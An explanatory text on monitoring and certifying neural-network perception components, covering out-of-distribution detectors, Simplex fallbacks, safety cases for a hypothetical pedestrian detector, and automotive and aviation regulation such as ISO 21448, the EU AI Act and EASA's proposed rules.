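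The third kind of monitor checks for signs that the network itself is making an error. The simplest rejects any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Others compare the answers of several networks, or compare the network's internal values with those recorded when it answered correctly in training. A monitor can also check consistency over time, since a pedestrian 30 metres away cannot vanish in a tenth of a second.

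Many researchers call monitors of both the second and third kinds "OOD detectors", but detecting an unfamiliar image is different from detecting a wrong answer, because a network can get an unfamiliar image right or a familiar one wrong.

Plausibility checks against other sensors can catch errors that can't be detected from the network itself. If radar reports a solid object 20 metres ahead but the camera network reports a clear road, the car should slow down. A network's own confidence is weaker evidence because it has the same blind spots as the network (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026, *GURU*).

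### Caught errors, false alarms and accepted inputs

Dario and colleagues express a monitor's performance as three shares of all inputs. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects, in other words the false alarms. The error rate that remains among accepted inputs is

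$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{residual hazard}}{1 - \text{safety gain} - \text{availability cost}},$$

where the denominator is the share of inputs accepted. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the risk and the share accepted, so testers should plot one against the other over a range of thresholds.

The researchers tested one simple monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images, under a strict standard for how closely its predicted box had to match the runway. The first, third and fourth columns below follow from their published figures.

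| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms, share of all images | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD (aircraft position and attitude) | 23% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 20% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal values of the network | 20% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

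Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The error rate among accepted images fell by only 2.5 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the ODD monitor's performance, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the permitted conditions even if the network is right about them. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

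Even a low rate of false alarms per image can be intolerable. At ten images a second, one false alarm in 1,000 images amounts to 36 an hour.

A monitor trained for a specific failure can do better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict when a detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. They set its threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The detector found 64.3 per cent of people in all the test photographs and 84.5 per cent in those the monitor accepted. With three conventional OOD detectors as monitors instead, the figure rose only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. Some of the new monitor's advantage comes from extra information, because its training included examples of misses and theirs did not. It also has to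 run a second large network on every image, which may be too slow for a moving car.

### Monitors that fail in the same conditions

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor helped much less in rain, snow and fog. With the same threshold, it raised the share of people found in those conditions from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. This cut the miss rate among accepted images by 16 per cent, compared with 57 per cent on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion claims about 85 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of image too, but its results average 34.2 per cent over six kinds, most of them artistic, such as cartoons and sketches.

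The runway monitor that reads the network's internal values had a similar problem. Under the heaviest sensor noise, the network's error rate rose from 20 to 82 per cent, while the share of errors the monitor caught fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Noise that disturbs a network also disturbs the values the monitor reads. The effect varies with the disturbance. In the brightest images, the same monitor caught 34 per cent of errors. The monitor based on image statistics rejected too many images. In moderate fog it rejected 79 per cent of them, although the network was wrong on only 26 per cent.

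In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 out-of-distribution detectors on ImageNet photographs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They then applied the same severe corruptions, such as noise and blur, to both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

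| Detector | Uncorrupted images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| RMDS (distance from training data) | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| ViM (distance from training data, plus the network's scores) | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| The researchers' adaptive method | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM's score of 30.3 per cent is worse than guessing, because it usually rated the familiar objects as stranger than the unfamiliar ones. The adaptive method holds up better because it updates what it counts as familiar or unfamiliar during operation. For a safety engineer this is also a drawback, since the monitor in use is no longer the one that testers examined. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) showed familiar objects in drawings and other artistic versions as well as in new photographs, and earlier detectors scored between about 50 and 69 per cent.

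A monitor's ability to detect an unfamiliar object can depend on what the object looks like. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, partly on photographs of skin with ink marks that the network had not seen in training. Most detectors did worse when the marks looked unlike the reddish lesions the network had learned to examine, so black ink was harder to detect than red. A monitor may therefore miss the kind of object that the network has learned to ignore.

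Retraining a network can also weaken its monitor, even if the monitor itself is unchanged. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 networks and found that advanced training methods can make such inputs harder to detect. Engineers who retrain a network to improve its accuracy therefore have to test its monitor again.

### The pedestrian detector with a monitor

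The hypothetical pedestrian detector from earlier misses 2.6 per cent of pedestrians. Suppose engineers add a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the misses in clear daylight, 80 per cent in fog and 50 per cent in night rain.

| Condition | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians encountered | Caught by the monitor | Silent misses left | Share of silent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 190 | 90% | 19 | 45.2% |
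| Fog | 40 | 80% | 8 | 19.0% |
| Night rain | 30 | 50% | 15 | 35.7% |
| All conditions | 260 | 83.8% | 42 | |

With the monitor, the overall rate of silent misses falls to 0.42 per cent, about a sixth of the original rate. Night rain accounts for only 1 per cent of encounters, but its share of silent misses rises from about 11.5 to 36 per cent. A pedestrian in night rain was 15 times as likely as one in daylight to go undetected before the monitor was added, and is now 75 times as likely to go undetected without a warning.

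An engineer who had only averages would get a better result than the true one. Weighted by exposure, the monitor's average catch rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.04 \times 0.80 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.892.$$

Multiplying the detector's 2.6 per cent miss rate by the 10.8 per cent that the monitor lets through gives 0.28 per cent, but this would be right only if the two failed independently. The true figure is one and a half times as high, because the monitor is weakest in night rain, where the detector's miss rate is highest.

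Multiplying within each condition avoids this error only if testers measured the monitor's catch rate on the detector's real misses. A monitor might catch half of the artificially corrupted images in night rain but very few of the pedestrians in dark clothes whom the detector misses. Testers should therefore run the detector and the monitor on the same inputs and count the cases in which both fail.

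The monitor's benefit also depends on the city. In the rainier city from the earlier example, with 12 per cent of encounters in fog and 8 per cent in night rain, the monitor catches only 69 per cent of the detector's 520 misses per 10,000 pedestrians. Silent misses rise from 42 to 160, and three quarters of them occur in night rain.

### The Simplex pattern

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. In the Simplex pattern, a complex, incompletely verified component controls the system while a simpler program monitors it. When the system approaches the edge of a region known to be safe, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the pattern to a 2001 paper by Sha, and researchers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft.

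Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a boundary it must not cross. The verified controller can only brake and hover. If the drone flies at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $a$ and takes time $t_r$ to respond, the switch has to happen before the distance $d$ to the boundary falls to

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Engineers can prove that this keeps the drone inside, whatever the learned controller does, as long as the drone's position, speed and braking figures are right.

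The pattern is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector. If the distance to the nearest pedestrian comes from the same camera network, then when the network misses a pedestrian, the switching program won't hand over to the verified controller, which would have braked. The distance has to come at least partly from another sensor, such as radar, and testers have to check how well that sensor detects people in the same fog and rain.

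### Time, a safe state and tests for the fallback

A fallback needs enough time to work. By the formula above, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a response time of half a second needs about 21 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road. At 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 31 metres. Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system wait for three alarms in a row before braking, but at ten images a second the wait adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

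*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a monitor for a robot-control model, calls for measuring usable lead time as well as misses and false alarms. The paper does not test a fallback, but it notes that repeating an action or aborting the task does not help the robot recover.

The system also needs a safe state to fall back to. A robotaxi can often stop at the side of a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a rear-end collision. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, though it can usually climb away and try again if the alarm comes early enough. Handing control to a person is an option only if that person is alert and has time to understand the situation.

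The fallback needs its own tests under the same challenge conditions as the component it replaces. Testers can trigger the alarm at each severity of fog and rain and record whether the car stops in time. Suppose the car with the pedestrian detector stops in time after 99 per cent of correct alarms in daylight, 95 per cent in fog and 80 per cent in night rain. The car would still fail to stop in time in about six of the 218 misses that the monitor catches in every 10,000 encounters, three of them in night rain. Testers also have to trigger the alarm when nothing is wrong, in heavy traffic and on wet roads, because every false alarm triggers the same manoeuvre.

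## How regulators and safety cases use robustness evidence

Developers use a safety case to connect test results to the decision about whether a system may enter service. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, describes as evidence and arguments that support a claim. Engineers often diagram the case in Goal Structuring Notation, breaking the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. If the case is built on robustness tests, developers also have to state which conditions it covers and what doubts remain.

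### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

The hypothetical pedestrian detector performs worst in night rain. Even with its monitor and fallback, the car would fail to brake in time for about 18 of every 100 pedestrians in those conditions. Suppose the developers therefore exclude night rain from the operational design domain (ODD) and write a safety case for daylight and fog.

| Part of the case | What the developers write | What an assessor would object |
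|---|---|---|
| Claim | In clear daylight and fog, the car fails to brake in time for at most 40 of every 10,000 pedestrians in its path | Why is 40 acceptable? The limit should come from a hazard analysis of the car, not from what the detector can achieve |
| Conditions | The car does not drive itself in rain at night. Rain and light sensors enforce this | Rain can start during a journey, and nobody has listed low sun or a dirty lens |
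| Evidence for the detector | It found 98% of pedestrians in 6,000 daylight encounters and 90% in 2,000 in fog | Was the fog real? Were the encounters independent? Did engineers use any of them to choose the network? |
| Evidence for the monitor and fallback | The monitor caught 108 of 120 misses in daylight and 160 of 200 in fog. The car then stopped in time after 99% and 95% of alarms | These are few misses from which to estimate a catch rate |
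| Remaining doubt | Nobody has tested attacks. Engineers will repeat the tests after retraining and record near misses on the road | How many near misses would take the car off the road, and who decides? |

The developers' figures give about 31 failures per 10,000 pedestrians, below the limit of 40. But the 95 per cent margin of error from the monitor's catch rates alone extends to about 41. The assessor could reasonably refuse the claim until the developers have tested more encounters. Testing four times as many would halve the margin and lower its upper end to about 36.

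The claim is also an average. On the same figures, the car fails to brake in time for 0.2 per cent of pedestrians in daylight and 2.4 per cent in fog. A separate limit for each condition would stop good results in daylight from making up for bad ones in fog.

### What the car standards add

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in night rain even when the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed.

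ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with foreseeable misuse and with hazards that arise because a specification is incomplete or a system performs inadequately in some conditions. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which such a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. If a detector overlooks chains, a chain across a driveway is a triggering condition.

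The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They reduce the unknown ones by searching for them in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Scores by condition help with the first task, and a search for failures helps with the second. Neither method can show that no unknown hazards remain, so developers set validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event. These targets have the same problem as any attempt to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing.

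ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. A developer who follows it carefully may therefore have tested thoroughly for fog and glare without testing any adversarial examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the car, and treat the datasets as safety-related products with their own requirements and checks. They also analyse how the component's errors could cause harm, write an assurance argument and monitor the component after release. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a detection rate for pedestrians, so developers still have to answer the assessor's question about the limit of 40.

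In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually intervenes only after a defect appears, as it did with Waymo. A car may therefore be on the road before anyone outside the company has assessed its safety case. In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples.

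None of these terms comes with a number or a list of conditions. The invented detector finds far fewer pedestrians in night rain than in daylight, which one assessor could call inconsistent and another could call as consistent as any camera can be. Nolte and colleagues examined such difficulties in applying the article to machine learning, and *Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi and colleagues, discusses robustness standards.

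The argument for the Act's wording is that one law cannot set a threshold for every kind of system. Its drafters left the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following ISO/IEC 24029 does not give a developer this presumption, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

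CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for the harmonised standards, missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to make the main standards available by the end of 2026.

The delay was a large part of the European Commission's case for postponing the high-risk duties in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

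Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under the laws for those sectors. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for this work.

### Matching methods to properties

To judge robustness evidence, an aviation regulator has to know which methods can establish which property. EASA's MLEAP report compares three groups of methods. Statistical methods calculate scores over a set of test data. Formal methods use mathematical proof. Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarks and people's judgements of a system's outputs. The table summarizes the report's ratings.

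| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training itself is stable | Suitable | Unsuitable, because the training algorithm is probably too large | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained network, before and after transfer to the target computer | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Bias and variance | Suitable | Poorly suited | Poorly suited |
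| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics | For very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Relevance (which parts of the input matter) | Unsuitable | Suitable together with empirical checks | Expert judgement |
| Reachability (avoiding dangerous states over time) | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Use on large problems | By sampling | Locally | Needs people |

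Bias here means a network's systematic error, and variance means how much the result depends on the particular training data. A training algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data do not greatly change the network it produces.

The ratings are judgements the project made in advance, and their meaning depends on the last row. "Suitable" under formal methods usually means a proof around particular inputs, while under statistical methods it means a result from samples, which can miss a rare failure. The MLEAP report recommends combining methods, and considers empirical ones mainly for low-criticality applications because they support less confidence in the result.

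Most of the evidence for the pedestrian detector would therefore be statistical. Engineers could add proofs for the braking calculation and a field trial to check that the simulated fog resembled real fog.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA has fitted these methods into the development process that aviation already uses. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, adds a second V for the learned component to the conventional one, which makes a W. The added work goes roughly like this:

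1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the aircraft system, and describe its ODD.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent of one another.
3. They train the network and verify it on the test data.
4. They convert it for the on-board computer and verify the converted network again.
5. They check the data and the training process independently, and return to conventional integration and testing.

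EASA calls the aim of this work "learning assurance". Its definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, requires adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The concept paper's numbered objectives require developers to choose performance measures and check them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Developers must also show that the conversion in step 4 did not make the network worse, and examine stability and robustness as EASA defines them.

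Another objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project partly to find ways to meet it, but the project's bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. EASA is therefore asking developers of deep camera networks for bounds that its own research could not reliably produce. These developers would have to fall back on separate test sets, statistical tests and simulation.

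The objectives on data have a similar gap. Developers must show that their data are complete and represent the ODD. The MLEAP team identified more than 15 factors that affect these two qualities and found that none of the methods it tried could isolate even some of them. It still considered the methods useful, provided that experts analyse the results rigorously.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. EASA can apply them to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. Before any general rule exists, a manufacturer can therefore learn what EASA will probably ask for.

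### The proposed rules, NPA 2025-07

EASA published its first proposal for general rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. The FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped write it, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's account of the requirements. Organisations would have to define the ODD and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to verify performance and robustness, set measurable performance indicators, and watch for deviations once the system is in service. The work required would depend on the system's effect on safety and how much authority it has.

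The proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It addresses systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's classification) and systems that work with them under human oversight (Level 2), but not advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). EASA told Halldale that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers may retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

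The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in aviation should meet the same certification standards as any other system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Applied strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, whatever their test scores. EASA has a milder requirement that users get enough explanation to know a system's limits and step in safely.

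The consultation was due to close in February 2026. EASA planned a second notice that year to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In June it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and Level 3. For a conference that September, EASA (2026) listed the first notice and the new concept paper among its recent work, but no second notice, so the framework was still a proposal.

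### ED-324, the missing industry standard

Regulators usually rely on an industry standard for the detailed process. Both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for conventional airborne software, so a manufacturer can prepare one set of evidence for both. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) has been writing an equivalent for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

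SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. It missed that target. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

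The first edition of ED-324 will cover only supervised learning with frozen weights, so it won't help with the unsupervised learning that NPA 2025-07 covers. Developers also can't use it if the hazard analysis results in a level higher than C. It leaves out information security, for which the committee is preparing a separate report, so a manufacturer could follow ED-324 in full and still lack an agreed method for handling adversarial examples.

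EASA worries mainly about whether the standard will arrive in time for its rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA objects to its content, because it concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed network meets them:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
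- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
- its expected error on new inputs;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- its sensitivity to changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA's objection is strong for learned components, since a careful development process can still produce a network that fails in fog. But measurements of the finished network cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of critical functions, so regulators need evidence about both the process and the network.

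### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA uses issue papers to handle new technology without waiting for a general standard. In an issue paper, it agrees with one applicant on how to show that a particular product meets the rules. Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

Collins began with a three-part white paper. The first part described the network's design, purpose and ODD. The second described the training data and how engineers had collected, prepared and used them. The third gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function's other requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards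 for types of equipment.

The agreement shows that the FAA can accept evidence about data and test performance for a component whose weights nobody can trace to requirements. The precedent is narrow, however, because the function is only advisory and rated DAL D, and its input is probably easier to describe than a camera image. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give no accuracy figures, robustness tests or thresholds for the network, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the FAA was.

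An issue paper lets a regulator learn from a real product at low risk, but the next applicant may have to negotiate again. EASA's general objectives give every applicant the same starting point, though some of them, such as the generalisation bounds, may prove impractical. A manufacturer that sells in both the United States and Europe may have to satisfy each regulator separately until the two agree on a standard.

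### The dispute over the highest levels

Neither EASA's first rules nor ED-324 will allow learned components at levels A and B. The committee behind ED-324 describes its limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain EASA's caution in a similar way, citing little operational experience and no accepted assurance methods. Testing cannot make up for these shortfalls at the very low failure rates that levels A and B require.

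Some engineers argue that a safety case can rely mostly on the system around the neural network. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the gaps in verifying AI "without architectural mitigation". One such mitigation could be the Simplex pattern, in which a monitor switches control to a verified fallback when the network behaves unsafely, so the network's own failure rate matters much less. But if the monitor needs another neural network to find the runway in camera images, that network has the same verification gaps.

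*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an argument at level A might look. Its hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown. The argument has to establish three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the users need, correctness that the system behaves as specified, and innocuity that anything in the system beyond its specification does no unacceptable harm.

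The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. The researchers assumed level A for the exercise and gave no weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence when they chose the example. Their work is therefore more useful as a template for an argument than as evidence that a camera network can meet level A. An assessor would also ask how often fog or glare affects all three cameras at once.

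Safety cases can also use exhaustive checking. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presents a collision-avoidance network combined with a lookup table as a route to certification. It describes an earlier safety argument, written in Goal Structuring Notation, that treats the table as the complete specification. Under that argument, checking for agreement with every entry is an exhaustive test against the requirements.

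Formal verifiers have handled image networks with far more than a few thousand neurons, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is too sweeping when it calls formal verification intractable above that size. But the verifiers covered only small regions around particular images, so the paper's practical objection still holds for cameras.

Checking a network's answers exhaustively against a table is a good argument for allowing some learned components above level C, provided that the table gives safe advice and the system runs the network only on inputs that engineers have checked. A blanket limit at level C treats such a component like a camera network of the same criticality, although engineers can specify every answer for the component and almost none for the camera network. The limit is justified for camera networks for now, because no table lists the right answer for every image of a runway,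 and no monitor has been shown to catch nearly all of their errors.
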